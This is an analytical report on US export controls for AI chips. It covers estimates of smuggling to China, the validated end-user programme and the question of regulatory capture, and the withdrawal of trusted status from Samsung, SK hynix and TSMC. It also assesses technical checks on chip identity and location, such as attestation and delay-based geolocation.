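If the charges are right, the end-user statements did not stop the sales, but they gave prosecutors a crime to pursue. A similar argument led to the German convictions over Heckler & Koch's rifles. But prosecutors may struggle if a buyer meant to keep the servers when it ordered them but sold them a year later. Sellers could make such cases clearer by requiring buyers to ask permission before any later transfer and to report where the servers are.

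### Why renting the chips was usually legal

None of these prosecutions is based solely on renting computing power to a Chinese company. Such rentals were generally lawful before 19 November 2026 because BIS treated them as a service, not an export. But in May 2025 BIS warned that exporters and cloud companies could need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train AI models for weapons or military intelligence.

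Whether Megaspeed broke American export rules depends on who controlled it and what it did with the servers. If a Chinese company controlled Megaspeed, the sales themselves may have been illegal. If Megaspeed was independent but sent servers to China without a licence, the shipments were illegal. If it kept the servers in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies for ordinary commercial work, it probably broke no American export rule at the time.

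Counting the servers in Malaysia could help show whether any had gone to China, but not who owned Megaspeed or who was using the chips.

### How many chips reached China?

C4ADS searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records for evidence of diversion. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the buyers got them through companies without the relevant credentials.

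The trade data showed another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together with the university purchases, these shipments total about $15.1 million, or 0.6 percent of the amount in the Supermicro-linked indictment.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. It counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and its search of government records covered about six months. The method is also likely to miss the more careful smugglers, because it relies on accurate descriptions of the goods. The findings are good evidence that restricted chips were still reaching China, but they can't show how many in total.

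Estimates of the total rely on more guesswork. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI estimated that chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. The two figures are hard to compare because CNAS counted chips over a single year, while Epoch AI added up computing power over several years, which gives newer, faster chips more weight.

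The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose investigators know of 50,000 smuggled chips. If they detect half of all smuggled chips, the total is 100,000, but if they detect only a tenth, it is 500,000. Finding another few thousand chips would change the estimate much less than changing the assumed detection rate.

Researchers also have to decide which allegations to include. At about $30,000 each, the price of the 56 chips in the Chinese contracts, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would amount to about 150,000 chips. The real number would be lower if the $4.6 billion includes the rest of the servers. Counting all these chips as smuggled could add about as many as CNAS's median estimate for 2024, but nobody has publicly established how many left Malaysia.

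## Why large firms gain most from certification

After cases like Megaspeed's, officials have good reason to prefer buyers they have dealt with for years, and those tend to be large companies. Certification also costs a large company less per chip, because some of the expenses are about the same for every applicant. Officials who want fewer licence applications will start by certifying the companies whose purchases require the most. Large companies can also afford to lobby over the criteria.

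A scheme can favour large firms without anybody having shaped it for them, because their cost per chip is lower. Critics often call this outcome "capture", but that term means shaping a scheme's rules or admissions to favour the large firms it regulates.

### Bills that don't shrink with the firm

Suppose lawyers, an outside assessor and a record-keeping system cost every certified operator $3 million a year, an invented figure. At $30,000 per chip, an operator with 1,000 chips would pay 10 percent of the chips' purchase price every year, while one with 100,000 chips would pay 0.1 percent. But each site needs its own guards and alarms, so a large company with many small data centers would lose part of this advantage.

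A Commerce official told GAO that applicants to the China programme had to show they had, or would have, the controls and data systems to comply, such as a system for tracking customers' orders so that inspectors could verify customer lists. Commerce let applicants choose their own methods, which probably helped smaller ones a little. But a big chipmaker would already have tracked its orders. Even so, one of the first five companies expected to need about a year after its approval to upgrade its systems.

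The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required much more. Oracle, a large American cloud company, had already complained of "huge, new reporting and regulatory burdens" in *Flood the zone or circle the wagons* (2024). In *America Last?* (2025), Oracle executive Glueck added that no data center abroad could meet the required federal security standard, because the standard requires a location under American jurisdiction. If he was right, no company would have started with a compliant data center abroad, though the largest would have had more staff to work on compliance.

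The smallest buyers could have avoided these costs. The rule let a company import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,699 H100s, without a licence. The burden would have fallen hardest on medium-sized operators, which needed more chips than that but had too few over which to spread the cost of audits. The exemption would also have covered fewer chips as chips became more powerful. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, said that some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP over two years.

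Small sellers are the exception, since they gain when a government certifies a large buyer. Once SMIC was certified, for example, a small American toolmaker no longer had to apply for a licence to supply it with listed goods.

### Eighteen percent of the licensed trade

The first five validated end-users had imported nearly $54.3 million of American goods under licence in 2006, according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Announces Approval of Five Chinese Companies for VEU Program* (2007). That was about 18 percent of all licensed exports to China, which implies a total of roughly $300 million.

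Large companies' best-documented advantage is that Commerce openly preferred them. It told GAO that it had designed the programme to cut the number of licences for high-volume buyers, and that approving five more companies could raise the share to 40 percent. In an announcement quoted in FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese firms for VEU status*, BIS spoke of removing "routine exports to specific, security screened companies" from interagency review.

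The 18 percent is a share of value, but staff time depends more on the number of applications. An official may spend as long on a $5,000 order of chemicals as on a $5 million machine. If the five companies placed a few big orders, certifying them would have saved much less than 18 percent of the work.

Choosing companies by volume only partly selects for safety. Officials have reviewed a frequent buyer many times, which is why the committee felt able to approve the first five companies without visiting them. A small company with two past licences lacks that record, however honest it is. Certification may then widen the gap, because the approved company gets its equipment sooner. Two of the first five said the status made long-term planning easier.

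Officials under both Bush and Trump agreed that certification gave its holders an advantage. Commerce expected holders to obtain goods "more easily than their domestic competitors", and in 2008 GAO listed this among the programme's anticipated advantages. By 2025 the government saw this as a fault. The holders were then "a handful of foreign companies", including Samsung and SK hynix, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) said that ending their status would put them "on par with their competitors". The announcement was partly political, since it called the programme a "Biden-era loophole" although the programme began under Bush and Biden only expanded it, in 2023.

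Capture by American chipmakers doesn't explain that final list well, because no American-owned factory in China had the privilege in 2025. American equipment makers did gain from easier sales to Samsung and SK hynix. Officials may also have wanted to protect South Korean factories from controls aimed at China, because South Korea is an ally.

### Who could have become a universal VEU

In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) expected Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta to qualify for the Diffusion Rule's universal status. They counted 19 requirements and four approving departments but thought these companies would find the process easy. They called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google".

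Even a large firm could reach or exceed the limit of 7 percent of its computing power in any one country. By the same analysis, Microsoft's planned investment in Malaysia would have taken it right up to that limit, and Oracle was far over it. Oracle therefore had a commercial reason to attack the rule, but Glueck's criticism of the formula is sound. A company could place more chips abroad if it installed more in the United States for video games, even though the extra American chips did nothing to make the foreign site safer.

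The table compares the three ways in which an operator could have supplied one country outside the allied group. All figures are in H100s.

| Operator's total fleet | Licence-free exemption, per year | Universal status | National status, by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,699 | 700 | 320,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,699 | 7,000 | 320,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,699 | 70,000 | 320,000 |

Universal status would have let an operator keep at most 7% of its chips in one country, while the exemption would have let it import up to 1,699 H100s there in a year. An operator with fewer than about 24,000 H100s (1,699 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 24,271) could have imported more in a year under the exemption than universal status would have let it keep, so universal status was designed for large fleets. But national status had the same ceiling for every operator, so a small one that passed the security tests could in principle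 have outgrown Microsoft in its own country. This weakens the accusation of capture, though it assumes that the small operator could have paid for the security and that its government would have reached an agreement with Washington.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs: Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points to another benefit for large firms. A country that had reached its cap could still get computing power through a cloud company that the US government had vetted. Customers who might have preferred a local supplier would then have had to use an approved one, usually an American one.

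### What companies asked for

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule first and took comments afterwards. BIS (2025) had 67 public comments on the docket by mid-May 2025.

The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that universal status "appears to be designed to create a global oligopoly" at the expense of smaller American cloud companies. Its members sell chips, so they have reason to prefer many customers to a few with great bargaining power. The association also warned that one big cloud company could use up a country's whole cap, and that the caps would encourage companies to apply early and ask for too much to block competitors. These complaints partly conflict because, according to Patel and colleagues, shipments to validated end-users didn't count towards the cap, so giving the big cloud companies universal status would have left more of it for everyone else.

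By contrast, the AI developer Anthropic, whose investors include Amazon and Google, strongly supported the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it asked the government to ensure that new AI infrastructure was built "in America and by American firms". Its main argument was about keeping China behind in AI. Favoring American firms is also different from favoring large ones, but in cloud computing the same few companies benefit from both.

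None of this shows who influenced the criteria. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Glueck both complained that the government had not consulted industry, though the association's complaint was specifically about "formal" consultation. If they were right, large firms did not write the rule through any official process. Oracle had also attacked a leaked draft. The final version was 168 pages instead of 200 and removed two countries from the list of favoured allies, but Glueck thought the substance had got worse.

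Microsoft, Google and Amazon could have made their case privately. American lobbying disclosures wouldn't settle this, because they list the subject and the total spending but usually not the clause a company wanted. The clearest change after lobbying went against the certification scheme. Four weeks after the chip sellers filed their comment, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, though the new administration may have wanted to drop it anyway.

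### American firms in Southeast Asia

The November 2026 rule favours companies by nationality, because its licence requirement for five countries exempts companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. The exemption has no minimum fleet size and no limit on shares, so a small American cloud company gets the same treatment as Microsoft. A large Malaysian company needs a licence however good its security is.

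Ownership figures give some idea of who could gain. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates that companies built 16 percent of Southeast Asia's data centers for their own use. The other 84 percent belong to landlords, which rent space to companies with their own servers. She counts 32 percent of the capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as linked to China through owners or tenants. The figure would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

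The two biggest landlords, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 percent of the ten largest landlords' combined capacity. Garcia Herrero expects operators with Chinese links to suffer most, because their main tenants now need licences and the American exclusion doesn't cover them. If the tenants leave, American cloud companies could take over the space and bring in chips without a licence. A local landlord might even benefit because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the exclusion depends on who receives or uses the chips, and that can be the tenant.

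It is still unclear whether American cloud companies will want the space. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and were considering selling all four, so the rule could also reduce the value of American investments. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites a source in Shanghai who said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. The market could therefore end up smaller, even if American companies gain a larger share of it.

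Investors expected Malaysian companies to lose. Shares in one, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19.35 percent during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). But BIS had announced the limits on Chinese customers at the same time, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the American exclusion alone. A property consultant told Mustaffa that funding was still available but had become "more selective", and that projects with no clear way to comply could struggle to get it. A big company can more easily wait for a licence without bank funding.

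### Why officials might be right to prefer large firms

A large operator has more future business to lose than a front company, which can simply close. Large companies also tend to have internal auditors, inventory systems and employees whose job is to notice missing equipment.

Large firms are also easier to inspect. If one company has 100,000 chips at five sites, an inspector can see all of them in five visits. If 100 companies have 1,000 chips each, the same coverage takes at least 100 visits, and officials have to investigate 100 sets of owners. This is a strong argument for certifying large firms when an agency has about a dozen inspectors abroad. When a company is American, prosecutors can also reach its managers and money, which justifies some preference for American firms of any size.

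Glueck argues that a cloud company knows where its chips are and what they are doing. The claim about location is convincing, since the company owns the chips, but the claim about use is less so, because the company often depends on customers to describe their work.

Size can also mislead officials, as Megaspeed's sudden growth suggests. A long record of inspected deliveries is better evidence than a large order, because a company with enough borrowed money can become large within a year but can't build a ten-year record that quickly.

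A large data center owner may also have dishonest tenants. On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix in Malaysia. Speedmatrix had reportedly run Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Serving Alibaba may have been legal at the time, and the report doesn't show that YTL broke any rule. But an official who had checked only YTL would have learned little about who was using the chips.

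### Telling capture from good judgement

A list of large approved companies is consistent with both explanations. Refusals would reveal more, but the public VEU list names only the companies that BIS approved. If officials refused small applicants with records as good as those of approved large ones, or made them wait longer, that would point to bias. Evidence that officials also refused large applicants with bad records would be reassuring. Companies that didn't apply because of the cost wouldn't appear among the approvals or refusals.

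Rule changes after lobbying are harder to interpret, because lobbyists are sometimes right, as some commenters on the China programme were about inspections. A change looks more like capture if officials can't give a security reason for it, or if it helps one company but not smaller ones that pose the same risk.

The most useful evidence would be violation rates by firm size, but these depend heavily on whether violations are counted per firm or per shipment. Suppose ten large firms commit 20 violations in 100,000 shipments, and 500 small firms commit 50 violations in 50,000 shipments. The large firms average two violations each and the small firms 0.1, so the rate per firm is 20 times higher for large firms. But the rate per shipment is 0.02 percent for large firms and 0.1 percent for small ones, which is five times higher. Officials deciding where to send goods should care more about the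 rate per shipment, or better still, per chip.

Even that comparison could be wrong, because a company with good auditors finds and reports more of its own violations. Random inspections of both groups would correct for this. BIS checks the companies it finds suspicious, so its results can't show which group is safer. Prosecutions aren't a representative sample either. They include a tiny alleged front company in Tampa and a co-founder of Supermicro, one of the world's largest server makers.

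### Holders too important to punish

Certification by volume has a second drawback. If officials approve a few companies to save work, removing them brings the work back. Suspending the first five validated end-users would have returned up to 18 percent of licensed trade, by value, to the licensing staff. Suspending those five and the five others that Commerce had in mind would have returned 40 percent.

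Removing a large firm can also hurt its customers. If three cloud companies ran most of a country's approved chips, removing one could interrupt the work of hospitals, banks and ministries that had done nothing wrong. Their government and the American chip sellers would object. BIS had less to worry about with Megaspeed, which held no certificate. It blacklisted the company eight days after confirming the criminal investigation, and Malaysia's trade ministry had data centers told not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

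The VEU record contains no clear test of this problem, because nobody has publicly proved that a holder diverted goods. The programme survived the plan to suspend it in 2008, but that plan was about inspectors' access, not misconduct. When BIS ended the chipmakers' status in 2025, it evidently did not want their existing factories to close, since it promised to license what those factories needed, though not expansion or upgrades.

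This weakens the argument that large firms have more to lose. In an earlier example, an operator could make $100 million from diversion but, if caught, would pay a $40 million fine and lose $960 million of future business. A 10 percent chance of detection was enough to remove the expected profit. But if the operator believes that officials would withdraw its status in only one case out of ten, the expected loss of business falls to $96 million and the total expected penalty if caught to $136 million. The chance of detection would then have to be about 74 percent to remove the expected profit.

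## What happens when trusted status is withdrawn

The legal process for removing a validated end-user (VEU) is short. A majority of the End-User Review Committee votes for removal, and BIS publishes a rule that deletes the company from the public VEU list. BIS does not have to propose the change or ask for comments first, and it chooses when the removal takes effect. When it removed three companies in China in December 2024, the rule applied on the day BIS issued it (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). In 2025 it gave three others four months' notice.

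Once a company loses trusted status, suppliers need a licence to send it goods that it used to receive without one, but the company keeps the machines it already has. American rules still cover an American-made machine after delivery, so the company may need permission to sell it. But if the US Bureau of Industry and Security also refuses new licences, the company has little reason left to let inspectors in.

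SMIC, one of the first five validated end-users, shows how much a company can do with what it already has. The Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 over its links to Chinese military companies. By December 2024, BIS's default was to refuse licences for SMIC, except for goods used on its older 200-millimetre production lines, which it judged case by case. In 2023 the research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. The American controls of October 2022 were meant to keep Chinese factories from making such chips at 16 nanometres or below. SMIC had bought some equipment under licence after 2020, so the processor may not have depended on equipment it received as a validated end-user.

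A chip factory needs a steady supply of spare parts and replacement tools, so losing access to them hurts it more each year. This gave the US government power over the companies whose trusted status it withdrew in 2025.

### Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC

When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, it at first exempted foreign-owned factories there, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix had the most to lose. Samsung has a plant in Xi'an that makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. SK hynix has a plant in Wuxi and another in Dalian, which it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020 for $9 billion.

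In 2023 the Biden administration expanded the companies' VEU status to cover most American goods, software and technology for making chips at their Chinese plants. This effectively let SK hynix import American equipment indefinitely (Nam 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*).

BIS announced the end of this arrangement on 29 August 2025. Its rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed Samsung, SK hynix and the Dalian plant from the list. *New limits on exports of semiconductor manufacturing technology to China* mentions press reports of a fourth removal. The fourth company was TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which said in early September that its authorisation for a factory in Nanjing would end on the same day as the others.

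The companies had 120 days from the rule's publication on 2 September to obtain licences. Their VEU status remained valid until 31 December, so they could have spent those months stocking up on equipment.

BIS estimated that the three removals in its rule would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year. That is about 3 percent of the 30,500 it processed in 2025, so the extra work was probably not a serious obstacle to the removals. BIS also estimated that companies would spend 495 hours a year filling in the forms, or just under half an hour per application, but it did not estimate how long its own staff would need to review them.

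As the old status expired, the government granted Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC annual licences for 2026. According to AsiaOne, these let suppliers ship certain equipment and technology to the factories, up to a set quantity. If one annual licence covers many deliveries, the actual number of extra applications may be well below 1,000.

BIS did not accuse any of these companies of misconduct. If officials had suspected a factory of supplying the Chinese military, they would hardly have let it import equipment freely for another four months. The change may still have had a security purpose, because BIS's refusal to license expansion or upgrades limits advanced production in China. But BIS changed its policy towards all foreign-owned factories there, so good conduct could not have protected any of them.

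### Why companies have lost VEU status

The known removals fall into few categories, and a proven violation is not among them.

| Cause | Cases | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | None made public | Nobody knows how the committee would respond |
| Company's request, or inability to keep meeting the requirements | Three companies in December 2024 | Removal took effect at once |
| Sale of the company | None found; SK hynix bought the Dalian plant from Intel | The plant stayed on the list under Intel's name until the 2025 removals |
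| Change of policy | Samsung, SK hynix and the Dalian plant in 2025, and TSMC's Nanjing plant | 120 days' notice for the three in the rule, then annual licences |

The law firm Morgan Lewis attributes the December 2024 removals to "inability to meet the requirements" (see table). That is a milder explanation than punishment, which is easy to assume because the same rule put 140 organisations on the Entity List. But the phrase could cover anything from a reorganised company that no longer kept the right records to one that had taken on a military customer.

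In November 2026 BIS withdrew some of its trust in approved packaging companies without removing any of them from its list. Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, have to presume that a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. One way to rebut this was to have an approved packaging company confirm that the chip had fewer transistors than a set limit, usually 30 billion. BIS had approved 24 packaging companies, six of them South Korean, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). BIS no longer accepts their confirmation if the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or certain other countries, including the five in Southeast Asia and Brazil that BIS considers prone to diversion. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through shell companies.

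This change took effect three days after BIS announced it. Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers that they would stop some shipments until they had American licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in 박 (2026), *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. The number of chips affected is not known. An industry source expected Washington to license ordinary smartphone chips eventually, but feared that the wait would disrupt production.

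The government gave 120 days' notice in 2025, probably because it wanted the factories to keep working. It gave only three days in 2026, probably because a long notice period would have given shell companies time to place orders.

### One year at a time

Annual licences give the government more control than VEU status did. Officials had to assemble a majority and publish a rule to end VEU status, but an annual licence ends unless they renew it. The quantity limit also restricts how much a buyer can misuse before the next review, when officials have a chance to notice a new owner or line of business.

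This leaves the buyer uncertain. In early November 2026, SK hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence for the equipment needed to keep Dalian running. Congress could also change the terms. Supporters of the MATCH Act, a bill that would hold suppliers in allied countries to the same restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China, want to attach it to the annual defence bill. For Samsung and SK hynix, the main question is whether the Act would exempt their factories, according to 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*.

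SK hynix also wanted a separate licence to equip an empty clean room, the dust-free hall where chips are made, at its second Dalian plant. Under VEU status, it would not have needed to ask. The company argued that this should be allowed because the room already existed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the United States did not want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade factories. Kessler had the better reading of the policy, which was about capacity, because equipping the room would let the plant make more chips.

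The negotiations soon expanded beyond Dalian to include investment in the United States. Solidigm, SK hynix's American subsidiary, was planning to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in New York State, and said it needed income from a larger Dalian plant to help pay for them. Its executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November. According to one of AsiaOne's sources, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler seemed excited about the investment at the first meeting. A member of a congressional commission on China thought the White House would ultimately make the decision.

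Solidigm dropped the New York plan in December without a deal, and the licences for the additional equipment had still not been granted, as The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports. The state governor's spokesperson blamed the Trump administration, though one source said a weak flash memory market had also contributed.

Commerce therefore did not relax its limits on Chinese factories in exchange for an American one, at least in this case. But it never formally refused the licence, and it helped the company revise its application several times. A company that has to reapply every year has good reason to offer something the government wants, and officials have a chance to ask for it. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is putting heavy burdens on the very companies whose investment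 it needs. That fairly describes SK hynix's position, but it doesn't follow that the government should have allowed the expansion, because a factory in New York would not reduce any security risk from more advanced chip production in China.

### When good behaviour isn't enough

Uncertainty can also weaken the threat of withdrawal, because a buyer who expects to lose its status anyway has less reason to behave well to keep it.

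For the imaginary data center operator with $960 million of future business to lose, a 10 percent chance of detection was enough to remove the expected profit from a $100 million diversion. Now suppose that business is worth $96 million a year for ten years, and that each year there is a 10 percent chance that officials refuse renewal for reasons unrelated to the operator's conduct. If a refusal is final, the number of years of business an honest operator can expect is

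0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.86

That is worth about $563 million. With the $40 million fine, the operator would have about $603 million to lose, so the chance of detection would have to be almost 17 percent to remove the expected profit.

The calculation leaves out a benefit of annual renewal, since the review itself can make detection more likely. This works if officials count the machines before each renewal, because the buyer then expects an inspection. If officials spend the meetings discussing investment in New York, the buyer still faces uncertainty about renewal, but nobody inspects the machines.

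Buyers who doubt their future access also look for other suppliers. Samsung and SK hynix reportedly began testing etching tools from the Chinese manufacturer AMEC in about 2024, for possible use in their Chinese factories (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools*). Both companies still had VEU status then, so the 2025 removals can't have prompted the first tests. Price may have been one reason. Both are also increasing their equipment spending in China through 2027, even as access to Western tools becomes less predictable (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). If Chinese tools prove good enough, the next American threat to withhold equipment will matter less.

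### British parts in a shared aircraft

A supplier may also be unable to cut off one buyer without hurting itself or its allies. On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 licences for exports to Israel. The foreign secretary, David Lammy, told Parliament there was a clear risk that Israel might use the goods in serious violations of international humanitarian law. But the government exempted parts for the F-35 fighter jet, unless companies sent them directly to Israel.

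British companies make about 15 percent of each F-35 by value. Many of their parts go to assembly lines abroad or into a shared pool of spares for all the countries that fly the aircraft, including Israel. Ministers argued that Britain could not stop its parts from reaching Israel without disrupting the whole fleet, on which NATO relies.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption in court. The High Court dismissed the case in June 2025, holding that it was for ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide whether Britain should withdraw from a defence programme they considered vital. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November.

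The government exempted F-35 parts because it judged that stopping them would do more harm than continuing to supply them, not because it found them safer than the goods in the suspended licences. Israel was flying F-35s over Gaza, and the government accepted that it was departing from its usual licensing criteria. The judgement may have been right, but the suspension therefore left out some of the most important British military exports to Israel. Britain would have had more influence if the programme could have supplied Israel without British parts, but ministers said there was no practical way to arrange that.

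The United States was less constrained in 2025 because it could let Samsung's and SK hynix's existing factories keep operating while refusing to let them expand. A supplier has that option only if it can separate the exports it must continue from those it can stop.

### Chips that keep running

An AI chip needs electricity, cooling and a network connection, but no further shipments from its maker. At the failure rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an operator with 100,000 chips and no replacements would still have about 97,800 working after five years. Even if the chips failed ten times as often, it would still have about 79,000 working.

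Withdrawal would mainly stop the operator from growing and from replacing old chips with better ones. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the TPP of the H100, so a competitor that could still buy new chips would soon move ahead. That would seriously hurt a commercial cloud company, but it would matter much less to an operator that wanted enough chips for one military project and already has them.

The notice period also matters because an operator could keep training models until it ends. With 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, an operator could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. It could finish four such runs in 120 days, or three in the 90 days that BIS has given data centers with existing Chinese customers. Taking the chips away afterwards would not recover the trained models, which the operator could copy and run elsewhere.

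Governments therefore need a way to act on installed chips besides cutting off the supply of new ones. Disabling the chips remotely would be the most direct, if the hardware allowed it. The host government can also tell data centers not to serve the operator, as Malaysia did with Megaspeed. A company that rents space can then lose its power and network connection within days, even if it owns the chips. But this method depends on the host government's cooperation, and it works less well against an operator that owns its building and has that government's support.

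## What chips themselves can verify

An AI chip is a computer with a network connection, so officials can learn some things about it without a visit. By contrast, an inspector has to visit to read a rifle's serial number, and a solvent leaves no serial number to check once a factory has used it. A chip can send proof of its identity over the network, and the timing of the message limits how far away the chip can be. It might also record the kind of work it does. These checks don't require a host government to let inspectors into the building. Getting that permission was the main obstacle in China and Jordan.

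Each advanced AI chip contains its own secret cryptographic key. The chip signs a message with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. Engineers call this attestation, and it is better evidence of a chip's identity than a label. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors in the Supermicro-linked case allege that people in the scheme set out non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. A replica could not have signed a message because it has no key.

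Timing tests can also reveal what type of chip is running. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) distinguished Nvidia's V100, H200 and B200 by measuring how long different parts of a chip take to reach its memory, without using Nvidia's keys. This could help officials check an operator's declared TPP, which depends on the type of chip.

### From a reply time to a distance

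Brass and Aarne proposed delay-based location checks for AI chips in a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the owner can't have prepared the answer in advance.
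4. The server halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The chip can't be further away than that.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is

½ × 0.020 s × 200,000 km/s = 2,000 km

If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, but it could be in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Bangkok. The real distance is probably well under 2,000 km, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. But signals travel faster through air than through glass, so a cautious official might use the speed of light in a vacuum. That would raise the limit to about 3,000 km, which no longer excludes Hong Kong.

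An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a slow reply proves very little about where the chip is. A fast reply can confirm that a chip is still near Singapore, but the check can't show that a missing chip is in China. If a chip answers late or not at all, officials have a reason to ask the owner for an explanation or send an inspector.

### What a tighter limit needs

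A server can place a chip within 100 km only if it is within 100 km of the chip and gets a reply in one millisecond. The time the chip spends signing counts toward the reply time, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit. Several servers work better than one because the chip has to be within every server's limit. Alpay and Alpay's tests on rented chips show how much the servers matter.

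| Test | Servers used | Shortest round trip | Tightest limit | False locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip in Sofia | 30 | About 32 ms | 3,168 km | Nine rejected, Reykjavik accepted |
| V100 | 167 | About 3 ms | 298 km | All 11 rejected |
| B200 | 168 | 0.79 ms | 79 km | All 11 rejected |

The B200 test began with 169 servers, but one reported a reply time that was physically impossible for its registered location, so the researchers discarded it. Officials therefore have to be as sure of where their own servers are as they want to be of where the chips are. Alpay and Alpay limit their claims to cases where the data center operator cooperates.

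The cost is low. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the 2024 report, estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. For a million chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year. A basic version has worked on H100s. But the method works only once a data center has installed and connected the chips, so it would not detect a chip that disappeared from a ship or a warehouse before then.

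*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the precision of chip location checks as relatively low. Officials could still tell whether a chip had moved from Southeast Asia to Beijing, but they might not be able to tell whether it had crossed a nearby border.

### If somebody copies the key

The distance is meaningless if a different device sends the reply. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that a skilled adversary with physical access to a chip might extract its key. The paper proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Before selling each chip, the maker would record how it responds to a set of secret challenges, and a server would later use each challenge only once.

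The researchers tested the fingerprinting on 24 H200s, with two challenges and ten runs of each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and using the better of two runs raised this to 100 percent. These results are good for so few chips. But at the single-run error rate of 1.2 percent, checking a million chips once would misidentify 12,000, and the rate could be higher with more chips to confuse. The researchers have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or move between sites.

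Speed is another problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1 percent variation in timing is 29 milliseconds, equivalent to 2,900 km of distance. Until the fingerprint is much faster or its timing much steadier, it will be more useful for identifying a chip than for locating it.

### Nvidia's software and the missing register

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Customers use it to monitor their chips across data centers. It uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

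On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia will also continue its own visits to customers. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 data center chips, fewer than the 140,000 that CNAS estimated smugglers had moved to China in 2024 alone. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

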